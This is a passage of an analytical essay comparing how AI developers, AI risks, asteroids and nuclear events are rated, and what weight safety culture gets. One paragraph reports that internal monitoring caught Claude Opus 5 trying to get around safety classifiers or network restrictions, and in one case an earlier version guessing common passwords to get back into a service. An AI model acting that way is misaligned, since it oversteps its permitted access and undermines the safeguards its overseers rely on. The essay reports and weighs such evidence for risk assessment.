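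### What culture and audit are worth

In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a sheet of SaferAI's governance scores for five companies, with the weights. Culture counted for 10% of governance and audit for 20%. The weights have not changed. In the revised paper, culture is still at 10% and the categories other than audit add up to 80%, which leaves 20% for audit. Using those figures, the category scores reproduce the published governance score of all twelve companies. The most that each can contribute to the total is therefore:

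culture: 100 × 0.25 × 0.10 = 2.5 points

audit: 100 × 0.25 × 0.20 = 5 points

SaferAI chose these weights deliberately, whereas those in the AI Safety Index are accidental. If all 65 criteria counted equally, the three on culture would contribute up to 4.6 points and the two on audit up to 3.1. SaferAI gave audit more than that and culture less. This is sensible for a team that reads policies, because a promise of an annual audit is fairly easy to recognise in a document and a good safety culture isn't.

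Companies also earn points under other headings for having independent experts validate their models of how harm could occur, and for letting outsiders review or repeat their tests and their checks on safeguards. Together these criteria can add 6.5 points, so external scrutiny counts for more in the ratings than the weight of the audit category alone.

But companies earn all these points for committing to be examined, whatever the examiner finds. If two companies promise the same annual audit, and one auditor reports full compliance while the other reports that executives ignored the framework twice, both companies keep the same score. The criterion closest to the content of an audit is whether a company commits to letting outside evaluators write their reports without interference. All twelve companies scored zero on it, which lowered their grades very little because it is worth at most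 0.2 points.

Culture makes little difference to the overall score. The culture scores range from 3% for Meta to 63% for Anthropic, and this 60-point gap accounts for 1.5 points in the total. That can still affect the ranking when companies are close. Anthropic's four dimension scores average 34.25 and OpenAI's average 33.25. If Anthropic deleted every passage on culture from its framework, it would lose 1.6 points and drop to second place.

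Culture can matter much more within the governance score. xAI scored 16% for governance and Google DeepMind 12%. If culture is removed and the other five categories are scaled up to fill the gap, Google DeepMind leads with 11.5% to xAI's 11.1%. Culture has a weight of only one tenth within governance, but it accounts for more than a third of xAI's governance score because the company scored so low in the other categories. A small weight limits how many points a category can add, but those points can still be a large share of a low score.

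### Why xAI outscores OpenAI on culture

xAI's culture score is surprising. In the July 2025 sheet it was 50%, against 12% for OpenAI, and both companies have since gained 8 points.

| Criterion | xAI, July 2025 | xAI, revised paper | OpenAI, July 2025 | OpenAI, revised paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tone from the top | 25% | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| Risk culture | 50% | 50% | 10% | 10% |
| Speak-up culture | 75% | 75% | 1% | 25% |
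| Average | 50% | 58% | 12% | 20% |

(The 1% is probably a misprint for 0%, since the published scale has no such level and a 10% would have raised the average to 15%.)

The Future of Life Institute's reviewers ranked the two companies in the opposite order in Summer 2026, giving OpenAI a C for governance and xAI an F. The comparison is only rough, because their governance domain covers more than culture and their evidence is more recent. But the disagreement is large enough to need an explanation, and most of the explanation is how SaferAI defines the three criteria.

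For tone from the top, assessors check whether the framework clearly expresses a strong commitment to managing risk. xAI earned half marks by stating that it "seriously considers safety and security" and by warning that AI could help people build weapons or escape human control. This score reflects what xAI chose to write, and almost any developer would probably say it takes safety seriously.

A company can earn points for risk culture by committing to build one or by describing things that contribute to it, such as training and drills. xAI got 50% because it might survey employees about "important future developments in AI". Such a survey could help with forecasting, but it would not show whether an engineer feels able to delay a launch. Anthropic also got 50%, for regular training in information security, an existing practice that covers only one part of safety habits.

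The speak-up criterion is more substantial, requiring clear whistleblowing procedures and a commitment to a culture in which employees report breaches of the framework. xAI commits to protecting whistleblowers, including those who report imminent threats to public safety to government agencies. OpenAI mentions a whistleblowing policy but doesn't promise in the framework that it won't retaliate. On this evidence, xAI deserves the higher score.

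However, OpenAI has a separate whistleblowing policy, which SaferAI's assessors don't count. The Future of Life Institute's staff do count such policies, and they scored OpenAI far above xAI. They also put Google second of the nine companies, while SaferAI gave it zero for speak-up culture. Some of the disagreement therefore comes from the two graders reading different documents, rather than from a difference between documents and conduct. A company can lose nearly all its points for speak-up culture if its protections are in a document that SaferAI doesn't count.

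xAI's conduct offers a clearer test of the method. The company had committed in its framework to share evaluation results, then released its Grok 4 model in July 2025 without a model card. An early draft of the framework contained specific capability thresholds, the levels at which a model would need stronger protection. Grok 4 exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyberattack skills, and the final version, published in August, no longer contained them. Stelling and colleagues report these facts, but under their rules a company that breaks a promise keeps the points it earned for making it.

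The final version also dropped a commitment to have outsiders test xAI's safeguards and replaced "would" with "may" in many places. The assessors therefore lowered several scores, including xAI's score for external audit, which fell from 50% to 10%. So the method does detect weakened text. But xAI's culture score rose from 50% to 58% between the two assessments because the assessors gave it more credit for tone.

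### Three limits the assessors admit

Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a written commitment may not match what a company does. Scores will be too low for a company with careful habits but a thin framework, and too high for one with a detailed framework but poor follow-through. They add that outsiders cannot tell these cases apart without independent audits.

Google DeepMind's score may have fallen too far in one area. An older version of its framework named three internal councils that review safety decisions, while a newer one refers only to an "appropriate governance function". Google DeepMind's score for having a committee that advises management on risk fell from 90% in July 2025 to 10%. The councils may still meet, but outsiders can no longer tell from the framework who is responsible, and a company that names nobody can more easily change the arrangement later. A lower score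 for accountability therefore seems fair, but the evidence doesn't show that Google DeepMind now manages risk worse.

The team defends its criteria by saying they cover things companies ought to publish, so a low score means that the framework, taken at face value, probably describes inadequate risk management. This defence works well for a risk tolerance or a pause rule, because outsiders can't hold a company to a rule they haven't seen. It works much less well for culture, which consists of what people habitually do. A company can't commit to having employees who speak up the way it can commit to testing a model every six months.

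Press coverage can make the problem worse. Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) presented SaferAI's July 2025 scores as a judgement of companies' practices, and described 100% as meaning that a company had carried out its mitigation measures in an exemplary way. SaferAI's scale encourages this reading because its description of the 100% level includes the phrase "Implementation is exemplary", even though the assessors see only what a company writes about implementation.

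Legal penalties might bring what companies do closer to what they publish. California's SB-53 requires large developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of it. The risk of a fine makes a company's promises better evidence of what it will do, although it remains unclear what counts as a violation. Companies could also respond by promising less. Replacing "we will" with "we may" on a lawyer's advice would lower both a company's legal exposure and its SaferAI score without changing how it treats risk.

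The second limit is that the criteria mostly cover whether a process exists on paper. A developer can earn points for a capability threshold set too high to catch a dangerous model in time, or for hiring auditors who lack expertise or independence. This is a serious gap for audits, because their value depends on who carries them out and what the auditors may look at. The assessors make some allowance for this. They marked Anthropic down for the narrow scope of its reviews, and they prefer auditors who are fully independent and have enough access, but they can only judge the arrangements that a company describes.

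Scoring also takes judgement, even with a checklist for each criterion. "Partially addressed" earns 25% and "moderately addressed" earns 50%, and reasonable people could disagree about which fits a vague paragraph. The four researchers revised their scores until few disagreements remained, which makes the final scores more consistent but doesn't show how closely another team's scores would match.

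A disagreement over one criterion barely changes a company's overall score. Raising the score on a criterion from 25% to 50% adds 0.2 points to the total for speak-up culture and 0.6 points for external audit. Consistent strictness or leniency matters more. If the researcher who first scored governance had consistently scored 25 percentage points too low, and the reviewers had agreed, every company would have lost about 6 points overall. OpenAI, for example, should then have received 39% instead of 33%. The ranking would hardly change, so the order of the companies is more reliable than the percentages.

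### Is a small weight a sound limit?

Whether a limit of 2.5 points is too low depends on what the culture score measures.

For a measure of promises, 2.5 points seems about right, and perhaps even generous. Google DeepMind could gain 1.5 points and overtake Meta in the overall ranking by copying the best passages on culture from other companies' frameworks, without training anyone or running a drill. A heavier weight would increase the reward for this kind of editing. The small weight also limits how much xAI's doubtful lead on culture distorts the ratings. If the other governance categories kept their relative weights, culture would have to make up about 40% of governance before xAI overtook OpenAI on governance.

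The same limit looks much worse if the culture score is supposed to capture conduct. SaferAI would give Alder and Birch the same score, despite Birch's treatment of its staff. Suppose SaferAI changed its rules so that assessors could count confirmed retaliation, and Birch's score for speak-up culture fell from 90% to zero:

90 ÷ 3 × 0.10 × 0.25 = 0.75 points

A developer that punished every employee who reported a danger would lose less than one point. One that scored zero on all three culture criteria would lose at most 2.5 points.

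Defenders of the weights could reply that with 65 criteria, any one important fact will have little effect on the total. Anthropic released a third version of its framework in February 2026, too late for the assessment, and dropped its commitment to pause on its own if safeguards fell short. Stelling and colleagues give Anthropic 50% for its earlier policy on halting development. That criterion is worth 3.25 points, so even a zero would lower Anthropic's total by only about 1.6 points. On this view, the total measures a framework broadly, and readers who care about pausing or retaliation should look up the individual scores.

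Readers can look up the individual scores, since SaferAI publishes them all, but newspapers report the total and people use it to rank companies. In that total, good documents can compensate for retaliation. Raising the culture weight to 20% or 30% of governance would be a poor solution, because it would also increase the reward for promises that merely sound good. SaferAI could keep the small weight for promises and add a separate rule for confirmed failures, such as a ceiling on the grade like the one in American nursing home ratings. It would then need evidence from outside the frameworks, and it would lose some of the simplicity of reading one document per company.

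### Yes-or-no indicators and letter grades

Other researchers have made different trade-offs between reproducible scores and scores that cover what matters. Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored 16 companies on 30 indicators that a scorer can settle with a yes or a no from public evidence. The commitments, which companies began making in 2023, include security testing and watermarks for AI-generated content.

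This approach should be more reliable than SaferAI's, because two scorers are more likely to agree on whether a company has published a report than on whether the report deserves 50% or 75%. The scorers also looked for disclosed behaviour, which is closer to practice than promises are. But a yes-or-no indicator can't distinguish a thorough audit from a superficial one unless someone adds another indicator for the difference. The commitments don't cover how a company treats staff who object, so Birch's conduct wouldn't affect its score.

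Eleven of the 16 companies got zero for protecting their model weights, the files that an attacker would need to copy a model. As in the AI Safety Index, a zero may mean only that a company disclosed nothing. OpenAI came first with 83%, whereas SaferAI gave it 33%. The scores differ because the first measures how far the company fulfilled fairly modest pledges, while SaferAI compares frameworks with an ideal taken from nuclear power and aviation.

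*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024), by Jide Alaga, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung, takes the opposite approach. It proposes seven broad criteria, spelled out in 21 indicators, and a grade from A to F for each criterion. The criteria include robustness, whether staff are likely to comply with the framework, and whether the people responsible for it have the power to carry it out. A grader could therefore give a low mark to a well-written framework that nobody at the company would dare to enforce. Because each criterion is graded separately, an F for compliance also isn't hidden in an average.

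Broad criteria are likely to make grades less reliable. Stelling and colleagues object that criteria such as robustness leave open which practices would satisfy them, and two experts could give the same framework a B and a D for defensible reasons. Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung suggest three ways to apply the rubric, including a survey and a Delphi study. A survey would collect many experts' grades and show how far they disagree. In a Delphi study, experts grade separately, see a summary of the group's answers and then revise their own. This usually brings the grades closer together, though some experts may give way to the majority.

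The third option, an audit, is the only one that could distinguish Alder from Birch. An auditor could interview staff, check what happened to people who raised concerns, and grade compliance on that evidence. Readers could compare her grades with another auditor's only if both used a common standard, and Birch would have to give her access. The rubric also remains untested, since its designers proposed it without grading any companies.

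## Scales that rate a technology or hazard

Scales that rate a hazard, unlike grades for AI developers, can mostly leave out the conduct of whoever is in charge. The Torino scale for asteroids leaves it out almost entirely. AI is harder to rate this way because the danger from a model depends partly on the company that runs it.

### An asteroid on the Torino scale

The Torino scale runs from 0 to 10 and covers possible collisions with Earth over the next hundred years. The astronomer Richard Binzel devised it to help his colleagues tell the public how much concern a newly discovered object deserves. In *The Torino Impact Hazard Scale* (2000), he bases the level on the estimated probability and energy of a collision. NASA's description of the levels, also called *The Torino Impact Hazard Scale*, attaches advice to each one. Level 3, for example, means at least a 1% chance of a collision that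 could cause localised destruction, and it merits attention from astronomers.

A telescope in Chile discovered the asteroid 2024 YR4 in December 2024, and automated systems soon found a small chance that it would hit Earth on 22 December 2032. IAWN's *Final Notification* (2025), from the International Asteroid Warning Network, put its width at 40 to 90 metres. The Planetary Society's *How astronomers rank dangerous asteroids (and what that means for you)* offers a rough guide to the energy: an asteroid the size of a basketball court could be as explosive as a one-megaton bomb. A court is about 28 metres long, and at a given speed and density the energy grows with the cube of the width:

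(40 ÷ 28)³ ≈ 3 megatons

(90 ÷ 28)³ ≈ 33 megatons

Both figures are within the scale's range for localised destruction, 1 to 100 megatons, so the level depended only on the probability of impact. For an object like this, a chance of 1% or more means level 3. In Smithsonian magazine's *The Riskiest Asteroid Ever Is No Longer a Threat*, Binzel said the level drops to 0 once the chance is below 1 in 1,000. A chance between those two thresholds means level 1.

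| Date in 2025 | Chance of impact | Torino level |
|---|---|---|
| 27 January | 1.2% | 3 |
| 18 February | 3.1% | 3 |
| 20 February | 0.28% | 1 |
| 23 February | 0.004% | 0 |

The figure for 20 February comes from the Space.com article *NASA massively lowers impact risk of 'city-killer' asteroid 2024 YR4*, and the others come from IAWN. The European Space Agency's probabilities differed slightly, peaking at 2.8%, but gave the same levels.

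The asteroid did not change during those weeks. ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 no longer poses significant impact risk* (2025) explains that astronomers were narrowing down its possible orbits. At first, a growing share of the remaining orbits led to an impact, but new observations then ruled out almost all of those.

The level doesn't depend on anyone's conduct, including how well a space agency is run. An agency could lower an asteroid's level by deflecting it, but only because the orbit would change. The level also doesn't show how good the data are. In *Asteroid Threat Scale Revised*, another Space.com article, the researcher Benny Peiser complains that the scale flags objects before anyone knows their orbits well enough, and he considers the reliability of the data the central issue. The asteroid 2024 YR4 partly supports him, since it spent just over three weeks at level 3 and then dropped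 to 0 within days. But NASA already warns in its description of level 3 that new observations will most likely lead to level 0.

Binzel concedes that no single number can perfectly represent a problem with several dimensions. To convey one of them, urgency, he recommends that astronomers always report the level with the date of the encounter. An impact in seven years calls for faster action than one in seventy, even though the level is the same. A grader could similarly publish a judgement of safety culture beside a rating without changing the rating.

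### Six colours for global catastrophes

Turchin and Denkenberger (2017), in *Global Catastrophic and Existential Risks Communication Scale*, adapted the idea to risks that could kill at least a billion people or end humanity. They wanted the public, policymakers and experts to be able to compare very different dangers, such as supervolcanoes and AI. Their scale rates a whole class of risk, so all asteroids together get one colour. Each colour corresponds to a range of probabilities for human extinction in the next 100 years and to a level of prevention:

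| Colour | Probability over 100 years | Matching level of prevention |
|---|---|---|
| White | below 0.00001% | none |
| Green | 0.00001–0.001% | minor tax incentives and programmes |
| Yellow | 0.001–0.1% | major programmes, such as a carbon tax |
| Orange | 0.1–10% | projects on the scale of the Manhattan Project |
| Red | 10–100% | rationing, population control, strict regulation |
| Purple | imminent | an economy on a war footing |

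The ranges are wide because the estimates are so uncertain. Turchin and Denkenberger also think the right response seldom depends on the exact figure. For example, they say an asteroid with a 5% chance of hitting Earth would call for nearly the same action as one with a 25% chance. But on their scale 5% is orange and 25% is red, and the two colours call for very different levels of prevention. Any scale with boundaries produces such cases, though this example makes it harder to treat the colours as instructions for governments.

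For many technologies, nobody knows the probability. In a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, Turchin and Denkenberger propose that a group of experts choose the colour in these cases, according to how much prevention the risk requires. This is somewhat circular, because the experts need some idea of how likely a catastrophe is before they can recommend a prevention effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project. A rough idea may be enough if the same response suits a wide range of probabilities. But Turchin and Denkenberger acknowledge that expert estimates for AI sometimes run from "inevitable" to "impossible", and no single response suits that whole range.

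Experts using Turchin and Denkenberger's scale may agree to move a risk up or down for other aspects of its severity, such as how preventable it is or how it interacts with other risks. Turchin and Denkenberger set no general limit on these adjustments because they don't want "too many restrictions" before people have used the scale in practice. For timing, however, they give specific rules. A risk that calls for action within about five years may go up by one colour, and they warn that raising near-term risks too far could lead people to neglect long-term ones. A catastrophe that has begun, or could begin at any moment, may go straight to purple. For example, asteroids are rated green, but the discovery of a large one heading for Earth would move the rating up by four colours.

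Turchin and Denkenberger's colour scale combines how dangerous a risk is with how much effort it deserves, so it is unclear whether being impossible to prevent should raise or lower a risk's colour. They rate the natural decay of the vacuum, a hypothetical event that would destroy everything it reached, as white, mainly because it is so improbable, but they add that nobody could prevent it. That is a good reason to put no effort into preventing it, but if the colour measured only danger, the lack of any defence would be a reason to raise it.

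They adjusted the rating for particle accelerators. The probability that an experiment sets off vacuum decay is low enough for white, but they chose green because accelerators are becoming more powerful and an accident could destroy other civilisations too. They moved the rating by only one step, though no rule limited them to that.

Turchin and Denkenberger rate AI red on the scale, which for human extinction means a probability of at least 10%. Yet in a second table, which sorts risks by probability and size, they put AI with harmful goals at 1 to 10%. They give synthetic biology the same probability in that table but rate it orange on the scale. AI may be rated higher because they list it among the risks that could destroy all life on Earth, and synthetic biology among those that could destroy humanity. Timing may also be a reason, since they cite forecasts of transformative AI within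 a few decades. They don't say which consideration moved AI to red, or whether both did.

The prevention required doesn't point clearly to one colour. Strict regulation of AI developers would fit red, but a very large research programme would fit orange, and population control has little to do with AI. Red is therefore defensible as an orange risk adjusted upward, but a reader who sees only the colour would assume the probability is above 10%.

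The probabilities in that second table assume that nobody does anything to prevent the catastrophe, so they don't depend on how careful a developer is.

### When AI risk tiers should use numbers

A company deciding whether to release a particular model needs a narrower rating. In 2025 the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at Oxford, brought together experts from government, industry, academia and civil society to discuss risk tiers. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) defines these as categories of expected harm, each with safeguards and other responses that a company fixes in advance. A scheme might have four tiers: acceptable, risky, dangerous and unacceptable. In one illustration, an 85% chance of minor harm and a 1% chance of serious harm would both be acceptable, while a 95% chance of minor harm and a 5% chance of serious harm would both be unacceptable.

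Caputo and colleagues want numerical tiers wherever the estimates are good enough, as in nuclear safety and aviation. They consider cybersecurity a promising case because defenders have long measured attacks and AI is likely to cause small incidents before large ones. Loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its developers' intentions, is much harder to quantify because the possible outcomes vary widely.

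When numerical estimates have unacceptably large error bars, structured scenarios should replace them. Experts would choose representative scenarios and describe how each could unfold. A scenario that had fully come about would mark the highest tier, and partial signs of it would mark lower ones. If even scenarios are impractical, a company should fall back on capability tests, which measure whether a model can do something dangerous. Companies have mostly done the reverse, relying on capability tests because they are simpler to run. But these tests don't show how many people would misuse a model or whether they could get past its safeguards.

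This order of methods is sensible, but Caputo and colleagues don't specify how large an error bar is unacceptable. Two companies with the same evidence could choose different methods, and each might prefer the one that puts its model in a lower tier. An outside body could prevent this by setting the threshold in advance.

Caputo and colleagues propose a one-way adjustment called a safety buffer. A model just below a tier boundary should go into the higher tier if measurement error could put its true risk there. Suppose a tier begins at a 5% chance of serious harm and the estimate could be wrong by two percentage points. A model estimated at 4% would then go into the higher tier, since its true risk might be 6%. The buffer should grow with the measurement error and with the seriousness of the tier, though they suggest no sizes. This is much more disciplined than the colour scale's general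 permission to adjust, because the buffer can only increase caution and it shrinks as measurement improves.

Unlike the colours, the tiers can also take safeguards into account. A company might train its model to refuse dangerous requests, estimate how far this reduces the risk, and move the model to a lower tier. To make that estimate, it has to judge how likely attackers are to steal the model or get around the refusals, which depends partly on how well its staff do their jobs. But Caputo and colleagues say that if attackers can remove the safeguards, an extremely capable model may belong in the unacceptable tier whatever safeguards the company adds.

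### What Anthropic means by "very low"

Anthropic also rates the risk from its models in words. In July 2026, its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 rated overall alignment risk as "very low, but higher than for models released before Claude Mythos Preview". Alignment risk here means the risk that models contribute substantially to serious harm by taking actions their developer did not intend. This definition is reasonably clear, but the discussion of the rating doesn't give a probability for "very low" or explain what would raise the rating to "low".

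Other parts of the same document are more precise. For example, a model crosses Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research if it could replace the company's entire research staff at up to five times the cost, or if AI dramatically speeds up progress. Anthropic judges that Opus 5 meets neither condition. But these thresholds concern what a model can do, while the alignment label also depends on what it tends to do and whether anyone would notice.

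Between February and June 2026, Anthropic kept the label "very low" while reporting that the risk had risen. In February, it described the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 as "very low but not negligible". It then rated the risk for Mythos Preview as "very low" but higher than before. In June, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 again used "very low", though the risk was higher than for previous Sonnet models. Without a boundary between labels, readers can't tell how much further the risk could rise before the label had to change. In September, Anthropic rated misalignment risk for Claude Opus 5.5 as "low", which sounds like an increase, but the two labels alone don't show whether the risk rose or the company changed its terms.

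Anthropic's main argument for its grade of Opus 5 is that the model is no more capable overall and no worse aligned than Claude Fable 5, whose risk it had already rated very low. It supported this with behavioural tests and monitoring of the model's use inside the company. The monitoring caught Opus 5 trying to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions, or more rarely trying to access a service illegitimately, in fewer than 0.01% (100 per million) of the responses it covered. In one case, an earlier version of the model was accidentally logged out of a service and tried to get back in by guessing common passwords. Anthropic considers such incidents minor because the model was trying to finish a user's task, and its monitoring found no long-term deception.

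A comparison like this is reasonable for a model that resembles its predecessor, but it carries over any error in the earlier rating. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a post on the forum LessWrong about the previous Opus model, praises the card as thorough and honest but argues that some reassuring conclusions, including the "very low" rating, go beyond the evidence. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Claude Opus 4.8* that capabilities are improving faster than alignment techniques, so the risk keeps growing even though no disaster has happened. Neither criticism shows that the "very low" rating is wrong, and it is hard to say what evidence would show this because the term has no definition.

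Rating what a model can do also requires judgement. Opus 5 did about as well as Claude Mythos 5 on automated biology tests, but Anthropic judged it less useful for developing new biological weapons, partly because of a small experiment in protein design. Given 24 hours to produce 30 designs, Mythos 5 produced all 30, while Opus 5 produced 17 in one attempt and none in another, when it was idle for the last eight hours. In *Claude Opus 5*, thezvi objects that no competent user would let that happen in an expensive study. This criticism of the experiment seems right, since the risk of misuse depends on how much a determined person could get out of the model. But the dispute is about the model's abilities and doesn't depend on how well Anthropic is managed.

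### Whether safety culture belongs in the rating

Suppose Alder and Birch run identical models behind identical safeguards. At Birch, engineers are afraid to report faults, so the safeguards are more likely to fail. The expected harm from either model over a year is:

chance that safeguards fail × chance of harm if they do × size of the harm

If the first chance is 1% at Alder and 3% at Birch, Birch's model is three times as risky, although both models have the same capabilities. These figures are invented, and nobody has good estimates of how much a poor culture increases the chance of failure. A coarse scale might not show the difference. On Turchin and Denkenberger's scale, for example, tripling a risk would move it from orange to red only if it was already above about 3.3%.

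A rating of what a system can do should therefore leave culture out. Someone who steals Birch's model gets the same capabilities as someone who steals Alder's, and a government preparing for a theft needs to know what they are. If culture counted, Birch could make its model look less dangerous by reforming its management, and anyone who read the model's rating alongside a separate grade for the company would count culture twice.

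The case for counting safety culture is stronger in ratings that give credit for safeguards, as risk tiers can and Anthropic's labels do. Anthropic (2026) wrote of Opus 4.8 that catastrophic risks "remain low given our current mitigations". That judgement relies on people at the company to keep the mitigations working and to report problems honestly. Anthropic's most important evidence that Opus 5 can't replace its researchers is that they have used it extensively and it doesn't seem close to doing so. At a company like Birch, staff who thought it was close might not say so.

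The simplest rule would let evidence about safety culture reduce the credit a model gets for its safeguards, but never increase it. If a model belongs in the dangerous tier without safeguards and two tiers higher, in the acceptable tier, with them, confirmed evidence that staff hide faults could remove some or all of that two-tier credit. It could not push the model below the dangerous tier, because a bad culture can at worst make the safeguards useless. The size of the credit therefore limits the adjustment, and nobody has to choose an arbitrary limit. An open model whose users can remove the safeguards has little credit to lose, so the developer's culture should hardly affect its rating.

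## The international nuclear event scale: safety culture can add one level

An event scale rates something that has already gone wrong, so raters can tie evidence about people's conduct to a particular failure. Under the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES), such evidence can raise an event's rating by at most one level.

The IAEA and the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency developed the scale in 1990 to help governments tell the public promptly how serious an event was. Almost 80 countries have national officers for it, according to the IAEA's *International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES)*. The levels run from 0, for events without safety significance, to 7, for major accidents such as Chernobyl. Each level is meant to be about ten times as severe as the one below it.

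Raters assess an event under three headings and use the highest resulting level. Two cover actual consequences: harm to people and the environment, and damage to the barriers and controls that contain radiation inside a plant. The third, which includes safety culture, covers defence in depth, the practice of putting several safeguards between a fault and an accident. An event that weakened the safeguards without causing harm can reach Level 3 at most, because it only made an accident more likely.

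### From a fault to a base grade

For a reactor producing power, raters using the IAEA's manual start with what it calls the initiator, a fault that forces the safety systems to act, such as the loss of electricity from the grid. They establish whether the fault happened, how often it is expected under the plant's safety analysis, and how much of the protection against it still worked.

Suppose a reactor has four diesel generators to power its cooling if the grid fails. If one fails a test while the other three work, the event is Level 0. If all four turn out to have been out of order for a month, the event is probably Level 3, even if the grid never failed, because a fairly ordinary power cut could have led to an accident.

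When no triggering fault occurred, this table gives the base grade:

| Protection that still worked | Fault expected (over 1 in 100 a year) | Fault possible (1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100) | Fault unlikely (1 in 10,000 or less) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The minimum under the operating limits | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Less than that minimum, but enough to prevent an accident | 1 or 2 | 1 | 1 |
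| Not enough | 3 | 2 | 1 |

A plant's operating limits are its written rules on how much safety equipment must work while the reactor runs, and how long staff may run it with less. Where the table offers a choice, raters pick the lower level if plenty of backup remained.

A separate table covers triggering faults that did occur, and its levels are generally higher. An unlikely fault gets Level 2 even if every safety system works perfectly, because preventing such faults is itself part of defence in depth.

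### The adjustment and its limits

Once they have the base grade, raters consider whether the event points to a deeper weakness at the plant. Three factors can justify an adjustment:

- common cause failures, in which one cause disables several components that should back each other up
- inadequate procedures, such as the instructions at Three Mile Island in 1979, which did not fit the accident that the operators faced
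- safety culture issues

The IAEA limits the adjustment in three ways. All the factors together can add only one level, so an event with bad procedures and a poor culture rises no further than an event with bad procedures alone. Raters may not count a fact that already affected the base grade. The adjusted grade cannot exceed Level 3, which raters should use only if one more expected fault or equipment failure would have caused an accident.

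One level is a substantial change because it nominally represents a tenfold difference in severity, and the scale for defence in depth has only four levels, from 0 to 3. SaferAI's criteria on culture have far less influence on a company's score.

A drawback of the combined limit is that once one factor has added a level, further problems don't change the rating, however bad they are. The limit is still reasonable, because the factors probably overlap a good deal. Staff may break a rule because the procedure is unclear, and the procedure may be unclear because managers neglect safety. If each factor could add its own level, raters might count one underlying problem three times.

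The manual's example of an electrical failure shows how the ban on double counting works. A voltage surge stopped two of a plant's four backup power units, which prevented two of its four diesel generators from connecting. The base grade was 1, and the raters added a level for common cause failure because the same surge could easily have disabled all four units, bringing the event to Level 2. They also assessed the event by assuming that all four units had failed, and this time added no level because the base grade already included the common cause.

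In another example, a reactor lost all the machines that circulated gas to cool its fuel. Here too, the base grade of 2 already reflected the shared failure. The grade also could not rise to Level 3, because one further component failure would not have led to an accident.

The scale adjusts for these factors separately in some cases, but for transport and radiation sources, the IAEA builds them into the tables that give the rating. This saves a step but makes it harder to see how much safety culture changed the rating.

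### Signs of a culture problem

Raters may add a level for safety culture only if the event is "a real indicator" of a problem with it. The IAEA considers a violation of the operating limits one of the easiest signs to define. If staff discover that too little equipment is working and shut the reactor down as the rules require, the rating does not rise. If they keep the reactor running with the minimum permitted equipment for longer than the rules allow, a base grade of 0 becomes 1. Deliberately taking the plant outside its limits is also a reason to consider an increase.

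The manual's other examples are:

- breaking a procedure without prior approval
- a deficiency in quality assurance
- an accumulation of human errors
- a single event that exposes a member of the public to more than the annual legal dose
- cumulative doses to workers or the public above the annual legal limits
- failure to keep proper control of radioactive materials
- a repeated event, if there is evidence that the operator did not take enough care to learn from the first one

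All of these are conduct or results that an investigator can check without surveying attitudes. Some are better evidence of culture than others. A repeated event after a neglected warning is informative because the organisation had a chance to correct the problem. An excessive dose could come from a faulty instrument at a well-run plant, so raters still have to judge whether it reflects the plant's culture.

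The IAEA wants raters to make an immediate judgement if they can, without starting a long assessment. If the evidence on culture is unclear, they issue a provisional rating based on what they know, and the final rating takes account of a later investigation. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) follows this approach. Under its *International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES) Participation* (2026), staff submit a provisional rating if they need more than 48 hours to estimate an event's consequences.

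A plutonium accident at Japan's Oarai research centre shows how much early information can change. A bag inside a container ruptured and five workers inhaled radioactive material. The centre's operator first thought one man's dose could reach 12 sieverts over 50 years, but a specialist institute later put it at 0.1 to 0.2 sieverts, according to The Japan Times' *Severity of June nuclear accident rated level 2*. The regulator's Level 2 rating was still provisional. It also emerged that nobody had checked the container for 26 years and that the workers had not used a special device to check their masks for gaps. Such lapses are often unknown on the first day, which is a good reason to leave the question of safety culture open at that stage.

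In Britain, a nuclear site's operator proposes the rating for its own event, so it may have to decide whether its own safety culture was at fault. The Office for Nuclear Regulation's *The Role of the UK International Nuclear & Radiological Event Scale (INES)* (2021) deals with this conflict of interest by giving the final decision to a national officer, one of the regulator's inspectors. The officer can ask for more evidence and, as a last resort, impose a different rating.

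### Three events that end at Level 1

The manual includes worked examples, and three of them show how raters decide whether to add a level.

In Example 33, a diesel generator failed during a routine test and was out of service for about six hours. The plant's rules required staff to test the two remaining sets of safety equipment, but they did not do so at the time. Later tests showed that both sets had been available. The plant had therefore stayed within the minimum for equipment, which gives a base grade of 0. But staff had broken the rules without justification, so the raters added a level:

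0 + 1 = 1

No other equipment had failed, and skipping the tests had no physical effect. It still mattered, because until someone ran the tests, nobody knew whether the remaining equipment would work. A scale based only on the equipment would have left this event at Level 0.

Example 29 looks worse. After tests on 9 October, staff left four valves closed on a system that sprays water inside the reactor's containment building. One reactor returned to power on 14 October, and nobody noticed the valves until 1 November, so it ran for 18 days without the spray. The system protects against a large loss of coolant, which is an unlikely fault, and a different system could have done the job. The base grade was 1, and the raters added nothing:

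1 + 0 = 1

Leaving the valves closed broke the operating limits, which normally suggests a safety culture problem, but the base grade already accounted for this violation. The table usually rates protection that is below the minimum but still adequate one level lower than inadequate protection, which would give Level 0 for an unlikely fault. The IAEA did not want any breach of the operating limits to be rated 0, so it set the level at 1.

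The column for possible faults also has a 1 in that row, but that 1 follows from the usual logic and isn't raised by the breach. If the valves had protected against a possible fault, raters could arguably have moved the event to Level 2 without double counting. They would have needed to know why that cell has a 1, since they couldn't tell from the number alone which facts it includes.

Example 32 required more judgement. Staff calibrated the detectors that shut down a reactor when its power rises too high, but they used the setting for 96% power while the reactor was at 100%. They corrected the error about six hours later. Protection had fallen below the operating limits against an expected fault, so the table offered Level 1 or 2. The raters chose 1 because another shutdown signal was available and the detectors would still have responded to most faults. They then weighed deficiencies in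 the procedure against the short duration and left the rating unchanged:

1 + 0 = 1

This decision is harder to defend. Correcting the error quickly reduced the chance of an accident but didn't improve the procedure. If the adjustment is supposed to reveal deeper weaknesses, the duration should have mattered little. Another rater could reasonably have chosen Level 2, and the IAEA gives no figure for how short a lapse must be to outweigh a bad procedure.

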